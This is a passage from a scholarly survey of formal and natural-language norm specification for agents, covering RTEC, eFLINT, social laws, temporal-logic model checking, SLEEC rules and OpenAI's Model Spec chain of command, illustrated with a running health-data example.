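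Rules can also combine these intervals directly, through union, intersection and subtraction. For example, removing (1,4), (18,22) and (28,35) from (5,20) and (26,50) leaves (5,18), (26,28) and (35,50). In the running example, subtracting the emergencies from the periods when the coach holds the patient's data gives the periods when forwarding is forbidden. Combining intervals often shortens a specification. In Artikis and colleagues' surveillance video application, defining when two people are moving together takes six rules if they describe starting and stopping, but only one if it uses intervals.

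RTEC keeps its workload steady by processing only events within a recent *window*. If the window is longer than the gap between queries, RTEC can also correct its results when an event arrives late. Suppose the vault provider runs a query every hour with a 48-hour window, and the coach's notice from hour 20 reaches the log at hour 40. The queries from hour 35 to hour 39 list her as under sanction, and the query at hour 40 removes her from the list. If the notice reaches the log at hour 70, RTEC discards it, because by then the window starts after hour 22. Unlike Custard, RTEC allows for gaps in the records and revises its answers. The window should be at least as long as the time the provider waits for late evidence before imposing a penalty.

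RTEC originally computed each window from scratch. *Online Event Recognition from Moving Vehicles* (2019) describes a newer incremental method that reuses earlier results, but reports that computing from scratch is best when events arrive very late. In the paper's tests on vehicle data, RTEC processed events in real time on a single processor core.

Recent versions of RTEC also accept circular definitions, which are common in rules of procedure. In one argumentation game, whether a player may properly concede a point depends on the premises she holds, and those premises depend on what she has claimed and conceded. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026), which is mainly about writing such rules with language models, reports that RTEC is faster than three competing systems.

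### When one act counts as another

*Counts-as* rules connect the events in a log, such as clicks and emails, to the concepts that norms refer to, such as consent and notice. Artikis and colleagues take the idea from Andrew Jones and Sergot, who in 1996 analysed how an act can count as a different act within an institution. For example, banging a table with a mallet counts as closing a meeting only if the person doing it has the power to close it.

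An act performed without the required power has no institutional effect, but it need not be forbidden. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) gives the example of people who share a resource and ask a chair for access. Someone with a pending request lacks the power to make another. If she asks again, the chair ignores the request, but she faces no sanction because the rules permit her to ask.

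In the health vault, a rule could state that submitting the form counts as consent if the patient is registered. This would fix the Custard specification in which a form from an unregistered person still bound the provider. If the provider later accepts consent by voice, the drafter can add one counts-as rule without changing the consent norms. Counts-as rules also help show where parties disagree. If the coach's email went to a spam folder, the parties can agree that she owed a notice but dispute whether the email counts as one.

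People can also use a power to change the rules. In Artikis's system, participants can pause to vote on an amendment, and can start a further vote on the voting rules. For instance, the vault's users might shorten the deadline for a notice from 24 hours to 12. They would then need to decide which deadline applies to data that a coach forwarded just before the vote.

### Electronic institutions

An *electronic institution* organises these rules around roles and *scenes*. A scene is an activity with its own protocol, such as registration, an auction or payment. The protocol is a diagram of states, and each arrow is labelled with the message that moves the scene from one state to the next. In the original model, agents could send only the messages in the diagram, so the system regimented every rule.

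In *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues add norms that agents can break. In their language, the institution's state is a list of facts, including obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Agents add the messages they are attempting to send, and the program then produces the next state by applying rules that add and delete facts.

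The language lets a designer decide what a prohibition does, and the designer can block some messages and punish others in the same institution. One rule can accept a message only if it is permitted and not prohibited. Another can take 10 per cent of the sender's credit for attempting a prohibited message. A third can accept private information about someone else even if a prohibition covers it.

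Facts can contain unknown numbers with limits on them. A buyer who agrees to pay 1,200 for a car, for example, gets an obligation to pay some price of at least 1,200 at some time before 20. If the parties agree on an extension, a rule replaces the second limit. A deadline for the coach's notice would work in the same way, and the published rule for missed deadlines would fine her €20 if three conditions hold:

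1. She has an obligation with a deadline.
2. The deadline has passed.
3. The list contains no record of a fine for this obligation.

The rule moves €20 from her account to the institution's and records the fine. Without that record, the rule would keep applying until her account was empty. The rule doesn't delete the obligation, so she still owes the patient a notice.

García-Camino and colleagues' main example is a fish market where the auctioneer calls falling prices until someone bids. If several buyers bid at once, the auctioneer must restart at more than 120 per cent of the last price. If a single bidder can't pay, the bidder loses 10 per cent of the price and the auctioneer must restart the round. Most of the duties fall on the auctioneer, so participants can check her conduct too.

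When the same message is both obligatory and prohibited, such as a required notice that a court forbids, the designer can let either norm prevail or raise an exception for the institution to handle. The language has no general ranking of norms, so each type of conflict needs its own rule. It does not yet cover powers, which are left to future work, and it can work out what follows from a series of events but not which events would lead to a desired result. The language was meant to be declarative, so that a drafter could state conditions without worrying about how the program processes them, but it is only partly so because the order of the conditions in a rule can affect the result.

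### eFLINT

eFLINT began as an executable version of FLINT, a method for interpreting legal texts. L. Thomas van Binsbergen, Christopher Esterhuyse and Tim Müller review its design in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*. A specification declares types of fact, act, event and duty. Once the drafter has declared the basic facts, the running example looks like this:

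```
Duty notice-duty Holder coach Claimant patient Related to transfer
  Violated when late(transfer)

Act forward Actor coach Related to patient, transfer
  Holds when coach
  Conditioned by emergency(patient)
  Creates notice-duty(coach, patient, transfer)
    When Not(emergency(patient))

Act notify Actor coach Related to patient, transfer
  Holds when coach
  Terminates notice-duty(coach, patient, transfer)

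Event day-passes Related to transfer
  Creates late(transfer)
```

As in Custard, each duty specifies who owes it and who can claim it. `Holds when` is a *derivation rule*, which infers facts from other facts. Here it makes the act available to every known coach. `Conditioned by` sets the conditions under which the act is permitted.

The specification defines a transition system. A state is a finite set of facts marked true or false, and each act or event leads to a new state. Derivation rules add further facts within a state. If the coach forwards data outside an emergency, eFLINT marks that step as a violation but still carries out its effects, so the duty to notify arises. When `day-passes` occurs, the new state is in violation because it contains an overdue duty. A late notice removes the duty, and later states show no violation. In Custard the breach would remain recorded, whereas an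 eFLINT user must keep the whole path through the transition system to find it.

eFLINT has no clock. Another program has to count the 24 hours and trigger `day-passes`, so an error in that program could make a late coach look compliant.

To express counts-as rules, eFLINT separates physical acts, such as sending an email, from institutional ones, such as notifying a patient. The clause `Syncs with` makes the physical act trigger the institutional one. The link works in one direction, so recording a notification doesn't send an email.

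A drafter can also declare a type of fact as *open*, meaning that its truth may be unknown. If `emergency` is open and nobody has recorded whether there was one, eFLINT stops and prompts for an answer. This is safer than the usual assumption that anything missing from the records is false, at least when someone is available to answer.

### Eleven systems and two interpreters

Van Binsbergen and colleagues base their review on 11 software systems that use eFLINT. One handles casework for civil servants and builds its screens from the specification, so the buttons change when the rules do. Another combines parts of the EU's data-protection law with a medical consortium's agreement and generates access rules from them. The most mature has been in operation since October 2025 as part of a data exchange that the Dutch infrastructure ministry manages. Its checks include whether the parties to a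 transfer have agreed on a lawful purpose.

This is good evidence that eFLINT can express many kinds of rule, but weaker evidence that organisations benefit from it. The titles of eight of the 11 systems describe them as proofs of concept, and the review doesn't compare eFLINT with another language on the same task. Some systems also use only part of the language. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) notes that its implementation doesn't use duties, so it doesn't test anything like the coach's duty to notify.

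eFLINT has two main interpreters. The older one, in the programming language Haskell, was built for experiments. The newer one translates specifications for Clingo, an answer set solver. On artificial tests the Clingo version was usually faster, by up to 25 times on long chains of derivations, although it was slower at listing prime numbers. On the data exchange's 1,543-line specification, a scenario with 49 statements took 3.7 seconds with Clingo and 19.5 seconds with the older interpreter.

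Those 3.7 seconds are acceptable for approving a data transfer but would be a problem for a busy vault. The Clingo version can't yet accept events one at a time, so a program has to resubmit the whole scenario after each one. It also lacks open types and the distinction between physical and institutional acts.

The two interpreters can disagree when a fact depends on the absence of another fact. Suppose two coaches share a patient, and each is responsible for the notice unless the other is. The older interpreter picks one coach, and users can't predict which. Clingo returns both answers, so the drafter can at least see that the rule is incomplete.

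Van Binsbergen and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Lawyers without programming experience can't easily use the language. Neither interpreter can report the full chain of rules that made a fact true, which a coach would need to contest a sanction. eFLINT also treats a prohibition as the absence of permission and has no way to rank conflicting norms.

### What the programs cannot infer

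A deontic logician could object that these programs don't reason about norms. Standard deontic logic can be used to derive the ban on forwarding data to advertisers from the general ban, and to detect the conflict between the duty to notify and a court order against the notice. In the Event Calculus, `owesNotice` is just a label, and the program would compute the same table if the drafter replaced it throughout with an unrelated name. Artikis and colleagues concede that their treatment of permission and obligation may be too simple.

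Defenders of executable norm languages usually reply that the programs run and that they handle actions and time. Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that deontic logics in general do not handle actions and time, but Rong and Ding's logic handles both. Running a specification is still useful, because it exposes mistakes that readers miss. In the eFLINT paper's auction example, the prose gives the winning price as 140, but the code uses a larger increment and yields 180.

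Some of the missing inferences are also easy to replace. For example, if the drafter adds a rule that sending data to an advertiser counts as forwarding it, the ban on forwarding covers advertisers too. Because the drafter chooses which inferences to add, this doesn't reintroduce Ross's paradox.

Conflicts are harder to find this way, because running the rules on one history reveals a conflict only if it occurs in that history. The vault provider might not discover the problem with court orders until a coach receives one. To check every possible history, Artikis and colleagues rewrote the explorers' protocol in another language, C+, whose software can search the whole transition system. For three explorers and two rounds of bidding, where the longest history has 22 steps, the search confirmed that no explorer ever has to report on a contract she didn't win. The software was too slow to track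 duties while the protocol was running.

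## Norms as constraints to design and verify

The C+ search of the explorers' protocol covered every history that the rules allowed. Designers can do the same for other norms if they treat a norm as a restriction on a transition system. They model everything the parties can do, mark the steps or histories that the norm forbids, and prove what is true of the remaining behaviour. A norm is worth adding if the restricted system has a guarantee that the original lacked. For example, a ban on forwarding should keep a patient's readings private if everyone obeys it, but it shouldn't stop a doctor from getting them in an emergency.

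### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz's *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995) begins with a building shared by about a hundred robots, each with its own programmer. A central controller would have to handle every encounter, and robots that negotiate might have to do so at every step. If all the programmers adopt a rule such as "keep to the right" in advance, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation.

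Their worked example is a grid of n × n squares. Robots receive destinations at random times and must never occupy the same square. Under the simplest law, every robot moves constantly along one winding loop that passes through the whole grid. The robots never collide, even without sensors, but on a 100 × 100 grid a robot may need nearly 10,000 steps to reach the square next to it.

A better law sets up a coarse network of one-way lanes, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and prescribes a route inside the blocks between lanes. Robots then need to see only the adjacent squares. If there are at most about √n robots, a trip that takes t steps on an empty grid takes at most t + 2n steps, plus a term that becomes negligible on large grids. A trip of n squares takes up to three times as long as it would without other robots. Each programmer can still choose which destinations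 to visit and in what order.

In the general definition, a *constraint* pairs an action with a condition and forbids the action in every state where the condition is true. The ban in the running example pairs "forward" with "there is no emergency". A *social law* is a set of constraints, with at most one per action.

A law also changes how well an agent can predict the results of its actions. Turning left at a junction may end in a collision without traffic rules, but with them the driver can predict a safe turn. Stricter laws make results more predictable but leave fewer actions to choose from. To balance the two, the designer lists *focal states*, which agents should always be able to travel between. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal plan that gets it from one to the other whatever the other agents lawfully do. Forbidding all movement prevents collisions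 but isn't useful. A total ban on forwarding isn't useful either if one of the focal states is "a specialist has seen the readings".

Finding a useful law is NP-complete. The proof turns a propositional formula into an agent that has to pass through a row of states, one for each clause. Every variable x has two actions, "x" and "not x", and each works only if the law forbids the other. To pass the state for a clause such as "x or y or not z", the agent needs at least one of those three actions to work. A useful law therefore corresponds to a truth assignment that satisfies the formula.

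The problem becomes tractable if each state has few relevant transitions, there are few focal states, and the plans between them are short and follow a predictable path. Dropping the condition on focal states, length or predictability makes the problem NP-complete again. A slow search may still be acceptable, because the designer runs it once, before launch. When several laws are useful, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prefer minimal ones, which restrict agents no more than necessary, and simple ones, which demand less of the agents' abilities (*Choosing social laws*, 2000).

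### When some agents disobey

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the law, and name disobedience as a problem for later work. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge address this problem in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, using an even simpler definition. A normative system is a set of forbidden transitions, each of which belongs to the agent that causes it. Every state must keep at least one permitted transition, so that the agents always have something they may do. The designer deletes all the forbidden transitions and checks whether the remaining system meets its objective. To model disobedience, the designer deletes only the forbidden transitions that belong to agents that comply.

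In the paper's example, four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three computers. Ann needs the printer and a computer, Bob the printer and a scanner, Cat a scanner and a computer, and Dan only a scanner (the paper uses letters instead of names). The rule is that anyone who holds everything they need must then release it all, and the objective is that everyone keeps getting a turn. Ann and Bob must both comply, because either could keep the only printer. But their compliance isn't enough, since Cat and Dan could each keep a scanner and leave Bob without one. The objective is met if either Cat or Dan also complies, even if the other never does.

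A designer can't confirm that a group's compliance is sufficient to meet an objective by testing that group alone. If the objective is that something should remain possible, compliance by more agents can defeat it. For example, a specialist may be able to see a patient's readings only because one coach ignores an overly broad ban. If that coach starts to comply, the specialist can no longer see them. The designer therefore also has to check every larger group that contains the original one, which makes the problem co-NP-complete.

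### Norms that depend on history

The laws so far are *static*, meaning that an action forbidden in a state is forbidden whenever that state recurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, show that static laws cannot achieve some reasonable goals. Their example is a business ecosystem of producers and consumers. In the smallest version, one producer makes one item per round, two consumers both want it, and each consumer orders again as soon as it has received one. The goal is that every order is eventually filled.

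When both consumers are waiting, a static norm has three options:

- It forbids the producer to serve the first consumer, who then waits forever.
- It forbids the producer to serve the second, who then waits forever.
- It forbids neither, and the producer may serve the same consumer every time.

Taking turns would solve this, but the system state in which both are waiting doesn't record who went last. A *dynamic* normative system adds this memory through its own set of normative states. It also has a rule for moving between them as events happen, and a list of forbidden actions for each combination of system state and normative state. Two normative states, "serve the first" and "serve the second", are enough here. A first-come, first-served queue would also work.

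A designer could get the same effect by adding "who went last" to the model and writing a static norm for the larger system. But Huang and colleagues show that the number of normative states needed for this memory grows exponentially in the worst case, and that deciding whether a suitable dynamic system exists is EXPTIME-complete, whereas the static problem is NP-complete.

Memory also makes norms harder for newcomers to learn. If every consumer always has an order waiting, taking turns and queueing produce the same sequence of deliveries, so a new consumer who only watches can never tell which rule is in force. If she can cancel and reorder, she can find out, because under queueing she would move to the back.

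### Temporal logic

Designers need an exact way to write goals such as "every order is eventually filled". Temporal logic provides it with a few operators that describe a run of the system:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true in the next state |
| F p | p is true now or at some later time |
| G p | p is true now and always |
| p U q | q becomes true at some time, and p is true until then |

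Linear temporal logic (LTL) uses these operators to describe single runs. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts a quantifier in front of each one, either A ("on every run from here") or E ("on some run from here"). In the ecosystem, AG(ordered → EF filled) means that an order always *can* be filled, while AG(ordered → AF filled) means that it always *will* be.

With steps of one hour, the duty to notify in the running example becomes

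G((forward ∧ ¬emergency) → F≤24 notify),

where F≤24 p abbreviates "p, or Xp, or XXp", and so on up to twenty-four X's. The formula has a loophole, because a single notice satisfies it for every transfer in the preceding day. Custard closed that loophole by giving each transfer a number, and an LTL drafter would need a separate copy of the formula for each transfer.

A program can also test such a formula while the system runs. Alechina and her co-authors, in Villata's special issue, describe monitors that give one of three verdicts on the events so far: satisfied or violated, if that holds whatever happens next, and otherwise inconclusive. If the coach forwards data at hour 10 and sends nothing, the verdict changes from inconclusive to violated after hour 34. It can never be "satisfied", because she might forward something else later. In the worst case, the size of the monitor is doubly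 exponential in the length of the formula, so a long list of X's may require a very large monitor.

Guido Governatori argued in 2015 that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms. In his example, nobody may collect personal information without a court's authorisation, though destroying it unread makes up for the breach. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information. He translates "permitted" into linear temporal logic as "will eventually happen", and a run in which somebody collects medical data illegally counts as compliant.

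Alechina and her co-authors reply that the fault is in the translation. They write one formula for fully compliant runs, one for runs where the collector makes up for every breach, and one for the rest. The violating runs are those that satisfy

F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))),

where C is authorisation, D is collecting medical data, A is collecting personal data and B is destroying them. The three formulas classify every run correctly. This answers the charge that LTL can't express the norms, but permission has vanished from the result. The original rule on medical data refers to whether another act is permitted, and the formula refers directly to the court's authorisation, because its authors worked out the connection by hand. If the law later adds another ground for collecting personal data, somebody has to remember to change the medical part as well. Solda, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) avoid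 this choice by combining deontic and temporal operators in answer set programming, and they translate a fragment of their language efficiently into LTL.

*Normative temporal logic* restores an obligation operator in another way. It replaces CTL's quantifiers with O_η, "on every run that obeys the normative system η", and P_η, "on some run that obeys η". For example, O_η G ¬leak means that nothing leaks as long as everyone obeys η. Each operator specifies a normative system, so one formula can compare two drafts of the rules. Unlike in ordinary speech, anything inevitable counts as obligatory, as in standard deontic logic. If η forbids nothing, "obligatory" just means "inevitable".

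### What model checking decides

A model checker takes a finite transition system and a formula and decides whether the system satisfies it. If a formula about all runs fails, the checker can usually print a run that breaks it. Suppose the vault's designer has two goals:

- AG(forwarded → emergency): data leave the coach's hands only in an emergency.
- AG(emergency → EF informed): in an emergency, a specialist can always get the data.

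A total ban on forwarding meets the first goal but not the second. If the designer deletes only the transitions that forward data outside an emergency, both goals hold. If she strengthens the second goal from EF to AF, it fails again, and the checker's counterexample is a run in which the coach does nothing. The emergency clause permits the coach to help but doesn't oblige her to, which is easy to miss in the English version.

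Checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the model's size multiplied by the formula's length. For LTL, the time is exponential in the formula's length, which is often tolerable because the formulas are short. The model's size is usually the bigger problem, since thirty independent yes-or-no facts give more than a billion states.

Designers can also keep the forbidden runs in the model and attach penalties to them. Alechina and her co-authors describe logics that label runs with the sanctions they incur. A checker can then decide, for example, whether a coach can sell a patient's data without incurring at least two fines. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is harder than checking CTL.

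These results hold outside the model only if the model's terms match real behaviour. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) makes this link, called a *grounding*, an explicit part of a specification. A grounding assigns roles to people or robots, institutional actions to physical behaviours, and institutional objects to real ones. The same rules of football can then apply to children who use two trees as a goal and to robots on a marked pitch. In the health vault, a grounding for "forward" might list emails and file transfers but omit screenshots. A proof that nobody forwards data would then be correct, but someone could still share the patient's data through screenshots.

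### Safety and liveness

A hospital choosing between two sets of norms needs a way to compare them, because proving that one set meets a goal isn't enough to decide which to adopt. *KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) compares specifications by *safety*, meaning that nothing bad happens, and *liveness*, meaning that something good eventually does. Since autonomous people can always break a norm, *KONT* weakens both definitions by adding "unless someone is held to account".

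The comparison ranks norms by strength, as *Revani* did. Kafalı and colleagues take the ordering from Chopra and Singh's 2009 work on commitments and extend it to every type of norm. One specification is at least as live as another if, for every active commitment to a desired outcome in the other, it contains the same commitment or a stronger one. It is at least as safe if the same is true of prohibitions on undesired outcomes. For example, a ban on disclosing patients' data or discussing them with colleagues is safer than a ban on disclosure alone. A designer can increase liveness with the *Progress* pattern, which adds a stronger commitment, and safety with the *Fortify* pattern, which adds a stronger prohibition.

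All comparisons are relative to an *operating mode*, which lists what people are able to do in a given situation. In regular practice, patients can consent and physicians can log in, but patients can't consent in a medical emergency and physicians can't log in during a server failure. In one example, physicians may open a patient's record if she consents, and she is authorised to consent without conditions. Kafalı and colleagues conclude that the record is unavailable in an emergency. But by their definition, whatever someone is unconditionally authorised to do is achievable in every mode, so an unconscious patient counts as able to consent and the record is available. The definition should also require that the person is able to perform the act.

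Two specifications for surgery were tested with a constraint solver. The strict one doesn't let outside physicians operate, and the relaxed one lets them operate when practice isn't regular. The liveness score is the share of 48 possible procedures that a specification supports. The safety score is 1 minus the share of supported procedures that outside physicians perform.

| Specification | Score | Regular practice | Medical emergency | Server failure |
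|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Liveness | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Strict | Safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Relaxed | Liveness | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Relaxed | Safety | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The relaxed specification has no drawback in regular practice and supports 35 procedures in an emergency, compared with five under the strict one, which is a good argument for exceptions that apply only in particular modes. The safety scores are less reliable. During a server failure the strict hospital performs no operations, so the formula divides zero by zero, and the table lists the result as perfect safety. The score counts every operation by an outsider as a bad outcome but doesn't count patients who get no operation. KONT also ignores time, so it can't distinguish notice given within a day from notice given within a year.

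### SLEEC rules

Lawyers, ethicists and nurses are unlikely to write CTL. A group of researchers in Britain and Canada has developed a simpler notation for them, called SLEEC after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements it covers. The duty to notify takes one line:

```
when ForwardData then NotifyPatient within 24 hours unless emergency
```

Capitalised words are *events*, which happen at an instant, and lower-case words are *measures*, which the agent can read when it needs them. The part after `unless` is a *defeater*. If it is true, either the rule doesn't apply or the agent must give the alternative response specified in the defeater. A rule can have several defeaters, and the outermost true one takes precedence.

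*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) applies the notation to a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Rule R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Rule R3 requires a call within four minutes of the robot finding the user on the floor, but it has a defeater under which the robot must make no call for four minutes if the user doesn't assent.

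These rules have two formal meanings, each with its own tools. The first is defined by translating the rules into tock-CSP, a language that describes processes as sequences of events, in which an event called *tock* marks the passing of each time unit. A model checker compares the translated rules in pairs. Two rules *conflict* if no agent could always obey both, and one is *redundant* if obeying the other guarantees obeying it. For instance, a duty to notify within a week is redundant beside a duty to notify within a day.

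The other meaning is in a form of first-order logic, which a tool called LEGOS uses to check the whole set of rules at once. Three rules can conflict even if every two are compatible. For example, an agent may be required to call within four minutes, but forbidden to call in the first two or the last two. LEGOS also checks the rules against two lists that people must write first, one of concerns and one of the system's purposes. A set of rules is *insufficient* if an agent can obey all of them and still do something on the list of concerns, as when a health coach mines a patient's readings to sell supplements. It is *over-restrictive* if obeying the rules prevents the system from fulfilling one of its purposes.

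The robot's rules can conflict when the user falls and refuses help and the smoke alarm then goes off, because R2 requires a call that R3 forbids. Calinescu and colleagues say this happens when the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, and they describe R3's ban as lasting three minutes, although the rule specifies four. With a four-minute ban, the rules conflict only if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes, because after a later alarm the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time.

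R3 is also over-restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot from calling help for the person who needs it most. The revised rule adds a measure of whether the user is responsive. It forbids the call only if a responsive user doesn't assent, and it shortens the ban to one minute. In all other cases the robot must still call within four minutes of the fall.

The new measure fixes the second problem, provided the robot is given a way to detect whether the user responds. Shortening the ban removes the conflict with R2 but weakens the protection of the user's autonomy, since a conscious user who refuses help is now protected from an unwanted call for only one minute. Keeping the longer ban and lifting it whenever there is smoke would have resolved the conflict without that loss. A checker can prove that both repairs are consistent, but a person still has to recognize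 that the second is better.

The same tools can check a design for the robot against its rules. In the published example, engineers mistakenly let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it reacts to a fall. The checker prints a history with five tocks, or five minutes, between the fall and the call, one more than R3 allows. A fault can still return after such a check. The description of the finished robot includes a safeguard that blocks emergency calls unless the user assents or a more urgent rule applies. Read literally, this would again leave the unconscious user without help.

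This evidence comes from a single robot and a handful of rules, so it shows what the checks can find but not how often they find it. Other recent work concerns the tools. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the rules into input for standard logic solvers that already run on robot platforms. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) combines five checks in one editor and reports a preliminary study with eight stakeholders, whose feedback guided improvements to the tool.

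*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to help explain counterexamples from formal checks, which are lists of events and tocks that a lawyer or ethicist may not be able to read. One of the paper's sample rules shows why people need to read the results closely. It requires a call within two minutes of a fall, `unless emergencyLevel>L4 then CallEmergencySupport`. The drafter presumably meant "at once", but the defeater replaces the whole response and has no deadline of its own, so in the most serious emergencies the robot may call at any time.

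## Norms written in natural language for language-model agents

SLEEC rules are easier to read than temporal logic, but a drafter still has to list in advance the events and measures the rules refer to. An agent built on a *language model*, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives, can take its norms as ordinary paragraphs. A developer can put these paragraphs in the *prompt*, the text the model receives with each request, or train the model to behave as they describe.

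### The case for ordinary text

For the health coach's agent, the norms of the running example might read:

> The patient shared these readings so we can look after her health. Do not forward them to anyone unless she is in an emergency and the recipient can help. If you forward them in any other case, tell her within a day so she can protect herself.

These are the same three clauses with reasons added, which help in cases that nobody foresaw. The care robot's rule against calling without the user's assent was meant to respect refusals, and a reader who knew this would have noticed that an unconscious user hasn't refused anything. The first sentence of the paragraph also counts against mining the readings to sell supplements, which the three clauses alone don't rule out.

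People can also write and read norms in ordinary text without a logician's help. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, point out that symbolic approaches require someone to encode each norm by hand and have been limited to simplified environments. A patients' group can read the paragraph above and object to it, but probably couldn't do the same with an eFLINT file.

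A language model can also apply a norm's terms to the facts of a case. In a formal specification, a person or another program has to set the label `emergency`. A language model can read a message from the patient's daughter saying that her mother has collapsed, and classify the situation as an emergency without being given the label.

Language models lack a reliable place to keep norms. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares them with older knowledge-based systems, where a developer could add a rule and the program would apply it from then on. A model applies a rule in the prompt only while the rule is there, and retraining the model on each new rule is slow and expensive. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (Gürcan and Challenger, 2026) therefore proposes keeping commitments in a store outside the model and inserting the current ones into each prompt. Without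 such a store, an agent that forwards data on Tuesday may have no record on Wednesday that it still has to give notice.

### OpenAI's chain of command

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company rewrote it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the aim as good judgement in situations that a model's instructions don't address.

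Since these values can conflict, the Spec also ranks instructions in a *chain of command*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI (2025) set it out in detail in an earlier version:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a system message | Only OpenAI |
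| Developer | The company that builds the application, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can also replace the defaults |
| User | The person using the application, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI and developers; users can also replace the defaults |
| Guideline | The Spec | Developers and users, even implicitly |
| No authority | Web pages, tool results, quoted text | Ignored as instructions unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

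To find out which instructions apply, the model should collect all the candidates and discard any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. This procedure uses two of the lawyers' maxims, that higher rules override lower ones and later rules override earlier ones. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. This works because root rules are mostly prohibitions, and an agent that does nothing rarely breaks a prohibition. It would be a bad way to settle a conflict between two duties to act, such as notifying a patient and calling an ambulance.

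The levels also mark how firm a rule is. In OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, a fixed safety rule applies to a request for help with a bomb, while a user who asks for a roast can generally set aside the default against abuse. Guidelines are weaker still, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. In defeasible logic, the drafter has to write every exception to a rule, whereas the model can set aside a guideline because of any cue in the context that it considers relevant.

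OpenAI writes specific default rules for its models, although a model that can follow reasons could in theory derive many of them from the general principles. The company considers this impractical to do on the fly and finds that it makes behaviour less predictable.

### A patient outside the conversation

Suppose the vault provider builds the coach's agent on an OpenAI model. The provider is then the developer and the coach is the user. If the coach types "send these readings to my colleague", the provider's ban overrides that request, as it should.

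The patient has no level in the chain of command. If she emails the coach to withdraw her consent, the agent receives her email as tool output, which has no authority. The agent can treat the email as information, but it must honor her withdrawal only if the provider has written that it must. The chain of command determines who may instruct the model, but not who owes what to whom, which Custard requires the drafter to state in the first line of every norm. The Spec does protect outsiders in other ways. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which gives the patient some consideration but no power to withdraw consent.

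KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section in the October version of OpenAI's Model Spec on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and files. In one example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy, because information that is appropriate in a private answer may not be appropriate elsewhere. In another example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying one with changed bank details.

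The same section ranks evidence about what people want. The model should not treat a single request as a standing preference, and a preference it has inferred must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. Charlie, the visually impaired traveller whose agent learned that he puts safety before privacy, could therefore stop the agent from sharing photographs by telling it not to.

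In a text like this, examples largely serve the purpose that definitions serve in a formal language. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example has this weakness. It would be harder if a colleague were about to assign the woman work that is dangerous during pregnancy.

### Rules and character

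Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its model Claude with OpenAI's Model Spec. He describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. He thinks the October rewrite may have increased this difference.

Gürcan and Challenger give an argument for describing an agent's character, though they don't discuss either company's document. In their view, a list of norms makes duties explicit but gives little guidance on anything it doesn't mention. They would start by describing the agent's role, with its values, responsibilities and boundaries, and then attach norms and commitments to it. They don't think the description is sufficient alone, and their paper has no experiments.

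Breaches are hard to establish when a text describes the character an agent should have. An auditor can check a log to see whether the coach's agent forwarded a file, but whether the agent acted considerately is a matter of opinion, and the coach and the patient may well disagree. I would therefore write the ban and the duty to notify as rules, because the patient has to be able to point to what the agent did wrong.

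### Can models recognise a norm and a violation?

Chowdhury and colleagues tested five models on 30 stories of about 100 words each, covering five everyday norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm had six variants. In two, someone follows the norm, with or without praise. In three, someone breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander scolds the offender and punishes other bystanders for failing to react. The researchers had GPT-4o turn each story into a four-panel comic strip, and asked the models the same eight questions about the text and the pictures.

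| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.41% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 92% | 76.66% |
| Average of all five models | 95.33% | 83.58% |

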